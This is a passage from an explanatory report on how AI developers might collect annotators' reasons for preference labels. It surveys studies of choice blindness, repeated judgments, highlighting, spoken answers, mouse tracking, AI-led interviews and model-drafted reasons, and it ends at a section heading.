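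As people practice a task, its steps become automatic and no longer pass through short-term memory, so they have less to report. An annotator may give thinner reasons on her 500th item than on her fifth, even if she is rested and trying hard. Ericsson and Simon therefore quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's warning that such reports are reliable only for what they contain. If Ana never mentions tone, that is poor evidence that tone doesn't affect her judgments.

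### What people write after a swapped choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how people justify preference judgments they did not make. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After ten of those choices, participants saw a new page with a single answer, described as the one they had selected, and were asked to justify choosing it. On four of the ten pages, the answer was the one they had rejected. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for the failure to notice such a swap.

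Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. The justifications they wrote for undetected swaps were indistinguishable in length and timing from those for their real choices. Language models sorted the justifications by content, and a person checked the results.

| What the justification matched | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The answer the participant had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
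| The swapped answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| Neither, because it was too vague | 71 | 35.5% |
| Not applicable: the participant noticed the swap | 18 | 9.0% |

In one case, a user had asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer that linked the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

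Only 21% of the justifications clearly drew on the swapped answer, so the 91% figure is not the share of reasons that people invented. Among the justifications specific enough to match either answer, 62% matched the original choice, so many participants apparently remembered what they had liked and wrote that down without studying the page. Some people also noticed the swaps without objecting, since nine who had objected to none described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

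Some preferences may also have been too weak to remember. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. If many of the pairs were close, participants could easily have missed a swap.

The experiment shows that people can produce a fluent, specific reason for a choice they never made, but it doesn't show that they invent their ordinary reasons. After a swap, the page contradicts the person's memory, and some people trust the page. When the two agree, a person could be remembering their reason or inferring it, and the result might look the same. Wu's comparison rules out using length and timing to tell these apart. It would be more useful to sort the roughly 300 justifications of real choices by content as well, to show how many were just as vague.

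Wu connects the result to errors in preference labels, but the link is weak because ordinary annotation software records the label when the annotator clicks, before anyone could swap anything. The reasons are what could be wrong, and perhaps the annotator's later choices. Wu describes earlier experiments in which swapping people's choices between faces carried over into their next choices, and false feedback about their political attitudes shifted their voting intentions. So a reason can be false about the choice it explains and still predict later choices, because the person has started to believe it.

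### Does having to explain change the choice?

If explaining makes people approach problems in a more orderly way, as Ericsson and Simon suggest, it may also change what they prefer. On tasks with a correct answer, explaining can help, as it did for the Mechanical Turk workers who copied excerpts. With preferences, it might instead lead people to give more weight to qualities they can easily put into words, such as correctness, and less to charm or tone.

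That is an extrapolation, since the research Ericsson and Simon review is mostly about problem solving, learning and comprehension. Their 1980 model predicts large effects when people are asked for information they wouldn't normally think about, and small ones when they would have it in mind anyway. This suggests that an annotator who judges code by checking each requirement could explain the result without judging much differently, while one who goes by overall impression would have to start analysing.

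Whether people speak or write their reasons may also matter. Ericsson and Simon cite a creativity test in which people gave different kinds of ideas in writing than aloud, apparently because writing led them to evaluate and censor themselves. This is weak evidence that spoken reasons are less filtered than written ones.

Annotators are most likely to judge by the reasons they give if they list them before choosing, because they then have the list in front of them when they decide. But the developer gets a considered judgment, which may differ from the one an annotator would make as an ordinary chatbot user. Asking for reasons after a choice avoids this problem for that choice, but perhaps not for the next one, because the annotator now expects to explain herself. Ericsson and Simon make a similar point about experiments that warn people that they will be questioned.

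Asking people to talk while they choose can reveal more about how they decide than asking them afterwards, but it can also slow them down. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who spoke while deciding said more than people who spoke afterwards, and revealed more of the steps that led to the decision. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment on learning to tell patterns apart in which people who thought aloud solved as many problems as people who worked silently but took about 50% longer.

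A developer could measure the effect by requiring reasons on a random half of each person's items. If Ana chose the longer answer 70% of the time when she only had to click and 55% when she also had to explain, the requirement would probably be changing her judgments. The labels from the two halves would then reflect slightly different preferences, and a model trained on both would need each label marked with the half it came from.

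### When there is no preference to explain

Annotators may have no preference to explain on some items. Ghafouri and colleagues call answers given without a preference non-attitudes. They distinguish these from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind but which still carry some information about the person.

In PRISM, one participant saw the greeting "Hello" with the same friendly reply three times and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues class the first case as a non-attitude and the second as a constructed preference, since a neutral answer can look balanced or evasive.

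The researchers sorted 44 cases in which scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points, and attributed 57% to non-attitudes and 32% to constructed preferences. These shares don't show how common either is in PRISM, because the researchers excluded cases with smaller differences. The classification may also have missed some causes of the scores. PRISM participants compared answers as they went, so a plain greeting could have looked poor beside a warmer one and excellent beside a broken one.

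Asking for a reason helps with constructed preferences. If the person who gave 87 explained it with "balanced" and later explained a 54 with "evasive", the comments would reveal a conflict that the scores don't explain. For a non-attitude, the reasons would be misleading. Somebody could call the greeting friendly when giving it 100 and generic when giving it 10. Both descriptions are accurate, and the person might endorse both, but neither would predict the next rating.

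### Repeating the judgment

The simplest check is to give people some of the same items again after a delay. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, show why a single round isn't enough. They write annotator i's label for item j on occasion t as

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt.

Here μ_j is the item's true value, β_j is error caused by the item's difficulty, ρ_i is the annotator's stable tendency and σ_ijt is variation within the same person, such as a lapse of attention. In one of the paper's illustrations, one annotator marks a claim about vitamin D as true on both occasions and another marks it as false on both. In another, both annotators first mark a claim about Venus as true, and then one of them switches to false. The second occasion alone would show the same split on both claims. Asking twice shows that the split over vitamin D is a lasting difference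 between the annotators, while the one over Venus comes from a slip.

This version of the model treats a person's stable tendency as a kind of error. Chew and colleagues also develop a version in which the true label can differ from person to person, which suits preferences better. A developer modelling individuals wants to learn these stable tendencies, and the variation within a person limits how well any model can do.

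Suppose Ana must pick one of two answers for each item, and she gives the same verdict on 80% of the items she judges twice. If she is equally unsure about every item, she gives her usual verdict about 89% of the time (0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80), so a perfect model of her would be right about 89% of the time. If she is instead certain about 60% of the items and picks at random on the rest, a perfect model would be right 80% of the time. Without repeated items, nobody can tell whether a model that is right 75% of the time is nearly perfect or could still improve a lot.

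Ghafouri and colleagues recommend varying the repeats as well, by rewording a prompt or changing the order of the answers. Switching the sides of two answers would reveal the effect of position, which shoppers denied in the stockings study. None of these checks would reveal that a person consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative".

If annotators also give their reasons again, a developer can see whether the reasons are stable. But stability is weaker evidence for reasons than for choices, because somebody can repeat the same mistaken explanation. Testing whether a cited feature caused the choice means changing that feature. Nisbett and Wilson did this with a scene from a novel. Of the readers who saw a passage describing a messy crib, 86% said it had increased the scene's emotional impact, yet readers whose copy left it out reported the same impact. If Ana says she chose a program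 because it was complete, a developer could later show her the same pair with part of that program missing.

### Asking people to judge their own reasons

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested directly whether annotators endorse the reasons given for labels. Four annotators labelled 500 language-inference items and wrote a sentence to explain each label, producing 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four people received all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

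Annotators stood by 88.6% of their own explanations. The rate was 94% for "neutral" labels, 84% for "entailment" and 82% for "contradiction". Dropping labels that the annotators who gave them no longer supported raised chance-corrected agreement between annotators from 0.35 to 0.50, so some of the original disagreement came from judgments that people were willing to take back.

One item stated that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and asked whether it followed that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because the text gave a price in cents. Another pointed out that the text gave only a lower limit. In the second round, the first annotator rejected their own earlier explanation, although two colleagues accepted it. The explanation was probably an honest account of the original judgment. If so, it correctly reported what caused that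 judgment, even though the annotator no longer endorsed it.

The method has two weaknesses as a test of personal reasons. Annotators saw everyone's explanations together, so a colleague's argument could have changed their minds. They also judged whether an explanation made sense, not whether it had been their own reason. A majority of the other three annotators accepted 82.8% of the explanations, not far below the rate at which annotators accepted their own, so most of the explanations people endorsed evidently made sense to others too.

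Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second. Showing people only their own explanations would remove their colleagues' influence and, at the same pace, cut the second round to around four hours. For preference judgments, a developer could mix Ana's old reasons with plausible reasons that other people gave for the same choice, and ask her which one she judged by. If she picked her own no more often than chance, her endorsement would be weak evidence about her in particular.

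Neither repeats nor endorsement shows whether a reason predicts new choices. An experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe could be a model for testing this. People learning to sort items into categories wrote down the rules they were using. A week later, these participants sorted the items again using their written rules, and strangers sorted them using the same rules. The participants' new sorts agreed more closely with the strangers' sorts than with their own original ones, so the rules had left out something the participants knew when they wrote them. Agreement was high throughout, however, so the rules had captured most of what they knew.

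The equivalent test for annotators would be to give strangers Ana's reasons and ask them to predict her choices on new items. A control group would get reasons that somebody else had written to fit Ana's labels. Ana's own reasons would have to produce better predictions, since Nisbett and Wilson would credit a person with self-knowledge only if her report was more accurate than an outsider's guess. The swapped examples in PersonaJudge don't provide this control, because their labels changed along with the reasons.

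## Can a different way of asking reduce the work?

Developers can ask annotators to give their reasons in a simpler form, such as highlighting a phrase or ticking a box, or let them speak instead of typing. They can also track how annotators read, or have an AI interview each annotator once about what they look for in an answer. These methods can all take less time than having annotators narrate a replay of every judgment, but each loses some of what the annotator thought.

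| Method | Time or effort | Tried on preference judgments? |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting words | 2 to 2.5 times as long as a label alone | Yes, but timed on simpler tasks |
| Choosing from a list | As little as one extra click | Yes |
| Rating each quality | Several clicks per answer | Yes |
| Speaking | Faster than typing, but many people refuse | Yes, but not compared with typing |
| Tracking the mouse | No extra question, but slower reading | Yes |
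| AI interview or dialogue | 16 to 30 minutes per person | Not on pairs of AI answers |

### How the mouse changes what people highlight

What people highlight depends on how the software lets them select text. Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, had 332 people on Prolific label the same ten film reviews as positive or negative and then mark the words that supported each label. The researchers varied both the instructions and the software.

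Changing the instructions had little effect on what people marked. One version asked for the most important words and phrases, another for all the relevant ones, and another for 10% to 20% of the text. In every group, the median person marked about 9% to 13% of the words, and the groups mostly chose the same words.

Removing the option to drag the mouse across a phrase had a much larger effect. People could still mark a whole phrase by clicking each word, but the median share of words marked fell from 14% to 6%. Half of those who could drag marked all of "worst movie I have seen", compared with three of the 18 who had to click.

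*Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) reports that instructions can influence what workers mark. Some of its instructions included example annotations meant to encourage workers to mark complete phrases, which may be why those instructions had more effect than a change of wording.

Sullivan and colleagues' participants agreed almost perfectly on the labels but only weakly on the highlights (chance-corrected agreement of about 0.3). Agreement on highlights rose to 0.38 when people had to click and the instructions asked for single words. The amount these people marked also varied less, from 2% to 16% of the text, compared with 1% to 28% when the instructions asked for words and phrases. This design may suit a developer who wants consistent highlights, but it could hide real differences between individuals.

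Labelling with highlights took about 2.5 times as long as labelling alone. *ER-Test* paid 35 cents for a label with highlights and 25 cents for a label alone, based on rough time estimates that assumed a smaller difference. If the 2.5 ratio applied to PersonaJudge's 57-second judgments, highlights would add about 86 seconds to each, less than a third of the time the spoken accounts took.

In Sullivan and colleagues' study, some participants also marked words that supported the label they had rejected, such as "interesting" in "not very interesting". Marking both sides took 3.8 times as long as labelling alone. With preference judgments, Ana could mark what she liked about the answer she rejected, which would show what she was willing to give up.

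Like copied excerpts, highlights can't capture a reason that isn't in the text. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) notes that people can usually mark evidence for a sentiment, because it lies in positive or negative words, but may be confused if asked to mark evidence for a common-sense answer. For example, if Ana thinks an answer is too advanced for a beginner, there may be no particular phrase to mark.

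### What a fixed list leaves out

A list of reasons is quick to use and easy to analyse, but it can only record reasons its designer thought of. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people on Prolific judge ten pairs of answers each and explain every choice by picking one of five options: "More Helpful", "More Accurate", "More Concise", "Less Harmful" or "Other".

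The task was to choose the more helpful answer, so "More Helpful" as a reason only repeats the question. The list has no option for people who preferred an answer because it was longer, better formatted or pitched at the right technical level, although Zhang and colleagues found that all of these cause disagreements. These people can pick "Other", which doesn't record their actual reason, or the nearest reason on the list. The researchers also tested whether people who gave the same reason were more likely to agree on the answer, and the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

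Developers can build a better list from reasons people have written freely, as CH-Wang and colleagues did with three pilot annotators. A pilot that small can still easily miss uncommon reasons. If 5% of annotators have a particular concern, the chance that at least one of three randomly chosen pilot annotators shares it is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With 50 pilot annotators, the chance is about 92%. A text box beside "Other" would let annotators add reasons the pilot missed, though this would require some typing.

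Attribute ratings ask how good each answer is in several respects. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, annotators rated every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A developer can combine one person's ratings with that person's choices to estimate how much each quality matters to them. In the simplest model, the person prefers answer A to answer B when

Σ w_k × (a_k − b_k) > 0,

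where a_k and b_k are the person's ratings of the two answers on quality k, and w_k is the weight the person gives that quality.

Suppose Ana gives a program 4 for completeness and 2 for correctness, and gives a single line of code 1 for completeness and 4 for correctness. The program is ahead by three points on completeness and behind by two on correctness. If she picks the line, she must weigh correctness more than 1.5 times as heavily as completeness. One choice gives only that lower bound, but many choices would narrow down the ratio.

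The weights are inferred reasons, and they can cover only the qualities listed on the form. The ratings can also be unreliable if Ana first decides which answer she likes and then gives it higher ratings on every quality. Having her rate the answers before she chooses might reduce this, but it could also change her choice.

### Speech is fast, but many people refuse

Speaking a short reason takes very little time. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), homeowners answering fixed questions about windows and doors spoke for an average of 4.3 minutes and produced 609 words, or about 140 words a minute. At that speed, an annotator could say one of HelpSteer3's 10-to-50-word reasons in 4 to 21 seconds, plus thinking time. PersonaJudge's accounts averaged nearly five minutes, enough for almost 700 words without pauses. They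 probably took that long because of how much the annotators had to explain, so asking for a shorter spoken reason could save most of that time.

In *Testing the Use of Voice Input in a Smartphone Web Survey*, people who used their voice finished significantly faster than those who typed. People who recorded their answers also gave longer and more elaborate ones, but those who used dictation, which turns speech into text on the screen, gave fewer valid answers and less information.

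The main obstacle is getting people to speak at all. Revilla and Couper (2026), in *Expanding Survey Response Options*, review a series of experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to speak or type:

| Experiment | Outcome | Voice | Typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2017 | Completed the survey | 49% | 94% |
| Spain, 2018 (Android phones) | Answered none of six open questions | 63% | 2% |
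| Germany, 2019–20 | Abandoned the survey | 45% | 13% |
| Germany, 2021 | Abandoned the survey | 51% | 24% |

When Dutch participants could choose, 94% typed. More than half of those who answered by voice would have preferred to type.

Revilla and Couper tested a compromise on 1,001 people in Spain. They asked some people to speak first and offered a text box only to those who tried to skip the question. Fewer of them responded than in a group that could only type, especially when the researchers asked for a recording. But the typing group gave the lowest share of valid answers, and the speak-first groups generally gave longer answers and covered more themes.

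Paid annotators would probably refuse less often than these survey panels, because a developer can recruit people who have agreed to speak. Deng and colleagues asked about comfort with audio when screening participants, and later excluded only nine of about 300 for incomplete or empty answers. Participants rated their comfort with recording themselves at about 6.3 out of 7. But this recruitment leaves out people who dislike speaking or have nowhere private to do it.

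Spoken answers may also shorten less than typed ones over a long session. In the 2017 German experiment, spoken and typed answers were about equally long on the first question, but typed answers were shorter on the second and third. Revilla and Couper interpret this as a sign that typing tires people. Three questions are far fewer than an annotator's 100, so the difference could grow or disappear.

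People also give different answers when they speak than when they type. *New avenues in survey data collection* describes the 2019–20 German experiment, in which 2,402 smartphone users answered questions about their political attitudes. Spoken and typed answers differed in length, vocabulary, sentiment and topics. Gavras and colleagues (2022) call the spoken answers intuitive and the typed ones deliberate. A spontaneous reason may be closer to what moved Ana when she chose, but a typed one may give a fuller account of the standards she wants a model to follow. The survey experiments did not test predictions, so they can't show which kind of reason would better predict her choices.

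Transcription can introduce errors into both dictated and recorded answers, and a missing "not" can reverse a reason. With dictation, annotators can correct the text as they go, and 18% of answers in the 2018 dictation group combined dictation with manual editing. Recording takes less effort from the annotator, and staff can listen again later to check doubtful words.

Few datasets of explanations use speech. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) describes one in which a game player's microphone switches on automatically, the player explains their latest move, and software transcribes the explanation. PersonaJudge's annotators also spoke, but He and colleagues had no group that typed. Nobody seems to have compared spoken and typed reasons for the same preference judgments.

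### What a reading trace can show

De Langis and colleagues tracked how 300 annotators read. The software blurred the prompt and both answers, and annotators moved the mouse over the text to reveal it. The researchers estimated how long a person read each word from the time the mouse spent on it. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset.

Annotators reread something in 54% of judgments. They reread the answer they went on to choose in 38% of cases and the rejected one in 25%. They skipped more words in rejected answers, especially towards the end, which suggests that they often decided before they finished reading.

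Annotators who reread were more likely to agree with the others, while those who went back and forth between the two answers were more likely to disagree. Annotators who disagreed also read slightly more slowly (338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315). How much of the text annotators read was not significantly related to agreement.

The traces are still hard to interpret. One annotator lingered over a strange claim that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon", then chose the answer that contained it. The annotator may have found the claim funny, or disliked it but thought the other answer was worse. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge similar ambiguities in their measures. For example, reading only a few words can mean that an annotator was careless or that the choice was obvious.

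De Langis and colleagues' method records reading more closely than PersonaJudge's telemetry, which made predictions worse. PersonaJudge did not blur the text, so its annotators could read one part of the screen while the cursor rested on another. De Langis and colleagues also reduced the raw cursor movements to summaries such as the number of rereads, as PersonaJudge suggests. But they tested whether these summaries were related to agreement, not whether they could help a model predict a person's next choice.

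Mouse tracking can also bother annotators. In a pilot survey, 20 of 68 people mentioned it, and seven of them complained, mainly that it slowed their reading. The researchers recommend paying annotators for the extra time. Ordinary logging avoids this problem but records less about what people read.

### How a reflective dialogue works

An interview can ask a person to explain a general standard instead of a series of separate choices. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that does this through a written dialogue:

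1. The system groups examples of behaviour by their features and picks a typical example from each group.
2. The person judges each example, for instance as respectful or disrespectful, and explains why.
3. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others to consider.
4. The person explains why each feature does or doesn't matter. If their view has changed, they can go back and revise their judgments.
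5. The model judges a second set of examples, and the person explains the one it is least certain about.
6. The model uses the whole conversation to judge new examples as that person would.

For the fifth step, the system calculates uncertainty as

U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|,

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities the model gives to the two possible verdicts. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, U is 0.2. If both are 0.5, U is 1, and the person's answer should be most useful. The full method repeats this step until the uncertainty is low enough, but the researchers allowed only one round to save time.

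The system was tested with GPT-3.5 on two tasks. In the first, 21 people judged whether a character in a simple farming game behaved respectfully towards others. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should harm in an unavoidable accident. After the dialogue, everyone labelled 50 scenarios.

The table shows how well each method matched a person's labels. Each farming figure is the average of the accuracy on respectful behaviour and the accuracy on disrespectful behaviour, so a method that always gave the same verdict would score 50%.

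| Method | Farming game | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explained examples without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Small network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small network trained on everybody's labels | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue did better than explained examples alone on both tasks, although the car result was borderline (p = 0.05) with only nine people. It also did better than the networks on the farming game, where people's standards varied widely. On the car dilemmas, where people agreed more, plain labels worked much better than the dialogue. The networks had an advantage there because they received each dilemma as a list of 26 numbers, whereas two long chatbot answers don't come with such a list.

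The farming dialogues also took longer, averaging about 16 minutes compared with about eight for 30 labels. In 16 minutes, a participant could have labelled nearly 60 scenarios, so the study doesn't show that the dialogue was a better use of time than labelling more scenarios.

The dialogues revealed reasons that a prepared list could easily have missed. Participants used 12 different criteria for respect in the farming game, including whether the character collected garbage before apples. One person cared only about whether the character stayed in its own area, while three others each used seven criteria. Only two participants used the same set.

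### Do follow-up questions add anything useful?

AI interviewers get people to say more. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,800 people to versions of a survey about national issues, the economy, news and work. In one version, a chatbot could ask one follow-up question after each open-ended answer. On the two opinion topics, people who got follow-ups gave more specific answers and explained their views more often. The added text used more varied words but was no more distinct from what other people had written.

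That version took an average of six minutes, compared with three for the standard survey. Some of the extra time went to typing answers that people could choose from a list in the standard survey. People were also two to three percentage points more likely to drop out after the first question. Later follow-ups had no such effect, perhaps because those who disliked them had already left.

Deng and colleagues isolated the effect of follow-up questions more clearly. They gave 154 people fixed questions to answer aloud and had an AI interview 139 others on the same topics. Professional interviewers spoke to another 24 people.

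| | Fixed questions | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time participants spent speaking | 4.3 min | 8.1 min | 11.3 min |
| Words | 609 | 952 | 1,404 |
| Cost per interview | $33 | $33 | $163 |

The AI interviewer covered more topics than the fixed questions, and participants enjoyed both about equally. They spoke longest to human interviewers and sounded more engaged, but generally did not cover more topics.

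Even small models can conduct such interviews. Rogers and Carlsen (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 students to a text chat with a trained but non-expert interviewer or with a model small enough to run locally. The AI asked more than twice as many questions in a similar time and got about 65% more text. Only students in the AI group skipped questions. *AInterviewer* (2026) also compared AI and human interviews with students and found no significant difference in how relevant or specific the answers were.

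*What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) analysed 16,940 interview answers to see which contributed to a study's findings. Relevance to one of the study's main questions was the best predictor. Clarity and a common measure of how surprising the wording is did not predict it significantly. An interviewer collecting reasons for preference judgments should therefore probably ask what would make the person choose differently, and not simply ask for more detail, since longer answers aren't necessarily more useful.

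### Can one interview replace a reason for every item?

AI interviews can reach enough people. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages during one week in December 2025. It asked everyone the same questions and adapted its follow-ups to their answers. Anthropic had first tried the tool on 1,250 professionals. The Next Web, in *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, finds it plausible that this is the largest qualitative study ever conducted, as Anthropic claims. The article compares the study with an archive of 52,000 to 59,000 testimonies from survivors and witnesses of genocide.

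The participants were Claude users who volunteered for interviews about their hopes and fears for AI. They did not judge pairs of answers, so the interviews can't show how well general statements predict particular choices.

Interviewing each annotator once would cost much less than having them explain every comparison aloud. Half-hour interviews with the Community Alignment dataset's 3,603 annotators would take about 1,800 hours, compared with 18,900 hours for narrating every comparison. The interviews would cost about $120,000 to $230,000 at that project's hourly rates, including the $20 platform fee that Deng and colleagues paid per interview.

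But Deng and colleagues' results suggest that an interview is a poor substitute. They had a language model predict how each participant would rate adverts from 1 to 5 and rank marketing claims. The interviews covered the product and the brand but not the adverts or claims. The table gives the results for participants the AI interviewed. For ranking, 1 means the predicted order matches the participant's exactly, and −1 means it is the exact reverse.

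| What the model knew about the person | Average rating error | Ranking match |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 1.08 points | 0.31 |
| Demographics, interview and questionnaires | 1.03 points | 0.35 |
| The above, plus a response to one similar item | 0.85 points | 0.37 |
| The above, plus the person's explanation of the target item | 0.74 points | 0.61 |

Combining the interview and questionnaires made little difference, and neither improvement was significant in this group. The gains were significant among people who had answered fixed questions, but the model ended up equally accurate for both groups. The AI's follow-ups made the interviews richer but did not make people easier to predict.

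A person's response to one similar item reduced the rating error far more than the interview did. That response included the person's ratings and their explanation, so the ratings alone may have been enough. Deng and colleagues suggest that the response mainly showed how generous a rater the person was. It barely helped with rankings, where generosity doesn't matter.

In the last row, the model had already seen the person's explanation of the item, so the result isn't a real prediction. But it shows that people's reasons for particular rankings contained a lot of information that hadn't come up in the interview. Deng and colleagues argue that interviews bring out considered accounts of past decisions, whereas people often react to adverts on instinct. The model's explanations were also more analytical than the participants' own, particularly for adverts.

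Interviews may work better when they cover the same subjects as the choices annotators make. Deng and colleagues describe a study by Park and colleagues in which models used two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 Americans to predict their survey answers and behaviour in experiments. These predictions were better than ones based on demographics alone, but the interviews had covered many of the same subjects as the tests. To create a similar overlap for preference judgments, an interviewer could show Ana a few pairs of answers and ask which qualities she would trade for others, as Blair and colleagues' system does with its examples. A short dialogue like this, followed by ordinary labels, seems more promising than a general interview, but nobody appears to have tested it on pairs of AI answers.

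### When the interviewer supplies the reason

Follow-up questions can lead people towards an answer. In another version of Barari and colleagues' survey, the chatbot sorted each answer into a category and asked the person to confirm it. When people explained their view of the economy, they accepted 96% of the categories the chatbot proposed, but independent coders agreed with only 67%. Barari and colleagues conclude that people tend to say yes. People chose "None of the above" less than 5% of the time, while coders applied it to 10% to 40% of answers. Some of the gap could also exist because people know what they meant better than coders do.

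An interviewer can also change what a person thinks. Several participants in Blair and colleagues' study revised their idea of respect after the system suggested features they hadn't considered. The researchers see this as a benefit, because people often work out their preferences by reflecting on them. But it makes it harder to record why someone made an earlier choice, because they may explain it by a standard they did not have at the time.

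Even a neutral question can have this effect. Many people in Anthropic's interviews began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what being more productive would make possible, they talked about time with their families. They may have had this deeper motive all along, or the question may have led them to come up with a more meaningful one. Asking Ana why completeness matters to her could similarly lead her to give a sensible principle that played no part in her choice.

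Developers can limit the interview's influence on the answers they collect by saving each person's first answer before any follow-up and by asking open questions before suggesting a reason. They can measure that influence by having people label some items before the interview and similar items afterwards. Blair and colleagues collected their test labels only after the dialogue, so some of the system's accuracy may have come from changing people's standards to ones the system already had.

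## Can a model write the reasons instead?

A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any preference judgment in seconds. Developers could ask annotators to check a model's draft, or have a model infer rationales that fit labels people have already given. Inferred rationales have improved models that learn a shared standard, but nobody seems to have shown that either approach recovers what a particular person thought. Drafts can also change what people decide.

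### Drafts that a person checks

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested whether AI suggestions speed up annotation. They recruited 410 people, who made more than 7,000 annotations of excerpts from community discussions. In the main experiment, annotators marked which of 20 themes came up in each excerpt from New Yorkers' conversations about health and vaccines during the pandemic. One group worked unaided. The others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, shown as a plain list, a list labeled as coming from AI, or highlighted options on the form.

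Unaided annotators averaged 54 seconds per excerpt, while those with suggestions averaged 66 to 79 seconds. Some of the extra time may have gone on a question about how helpful the suggestions were, which only the assisted groups answered. But the researchers found no sign of the speedup they had predicted. Times also rose with suggestions from a second model and with discussions from Boston.

The suggestions had a large effect on the labels. Five people annotated each excerpt. Without suggestions, a majority of them chose only 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked, compared with 81% to 87% with suggestions. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. One theme, basing decisions on data, went from four excerpts to 19.

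The usual quality checks would have missed this. Assisted annotators felt more confident and did about as well as the others on test questions with clear answers. They also agreed with each other more because they had all seen the same suggestions, and higher agreement is normally taken as a sign of better data. Developers who check an LLM judge against such labels would also overrate it. GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when Schroeder and colleagues compared its labels with those of people who had seen GPT-4's labels.

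Islam and Goldwasser (2025), in *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?*, report a more favourable result. Their annotators checked moral themes that a model had assigned to social media posts about vaccination, along with the model's explanations. In a survey, they said the drafts reduced their mental effort and saved at least half their time. These are the annotators' own estimates, whereas Schroeder and colleagues measured the time people took. Agreeing was also much quicker than disagreeing, because annotators who accepted a draft ticked "yes", while those who rejected it had to find the right theme and highlight who was acting and who was affected. Some of the saving may therefore have come from annotators accepting labels they would not have chosen themselves.

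People also differ in how readily they accept a draft. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators with more negative attitudes to AI corrected its suggestions more often. They were more accurate overall, although they also changed more suggestions that were correct. If Ana distrusts AI and Ben doesn't, his record will contain more reasons that came from the AI's drafts than hers will, and a model trained on both records could wrongly treat this as a difference in taste.

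An annotator's edits to a draft show that they were paying attention, but not what they would have written without it. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of ambiguous videos, points out that annotators can edit a draft heavily while still working around its structure.

### From suggested labels to suggested reasons

Schroeder and colleagues tested suggested labels, and the explanations in Islam and Goldwasser's study accompanied a suggested label. Nobody seems to have tested the version that matters most here, in which annotators choose for themselves and then check a model's draft of their reasons.

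The nearest evidence is in *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), for which GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against answers to common-sense questions. For example, one question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the argument against "bedroom" was that many people share theirs. Participants read an argument for the answer, an argument against it, or both, and rated how plausible the answer was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers collected 3,000 ratings and compared them with earlier ratings of the same answers without arguments. The table shows the change in the average rating for each of the two question sets.

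| Argument shown | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| For | −0.26, −0.44 | +0.47, +0.45 |
| Against | −1.39, −1.08 | −0.49, −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75, −0.65 | +0.05, −0.17 |

Arguments for a correct answer made people rate it lower. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people question how certain it is. Some of these changes could also reflect differences between the old and new participants. But such differences can't explain why ratings of the same wrong answers differed by almost a full point depending on whether the arguments were for or against them, because the researchers collected both sets of ratings for the new study.

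These people were judging everyday situations, on which they hardly needed a model's advice, yet the arguments still influenced them. Annotators should therefore record a preference before they see any suggested reasons. This keeps the suggestions from influencing that preference, but annotators may still accept whichever reason sounds best instead of giving their own. A persuasive suggestion may also give them a new criterion that affects their later choices.

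In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) propose a version of this called "select-and-validate". A person gives a rating, a model writes several accounts of how someone might have reached it, and the person picks the one closest to their own reasoning. The researchers expect this to take much less effort than writing an account from scratch, but they haven't tested it.

The model-written options would need to be a sentence or two each to save much time. One example in the paper is about 220 words long. Reading four of that length would take more than four minutes at the speed de Langis and colleagues recorded with their blurred text, almost as long as PersonaJudge's annotators spent speaking.

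A shortlist also has the weaknesses of any fixed list, so developers could ask annotators for a few words of their own before showing it, and include "none of these" as an option. They could also add a reason that is plainly false of the chosen answer, to identify annotators who pick without reading.

### How to infer a reason from a label

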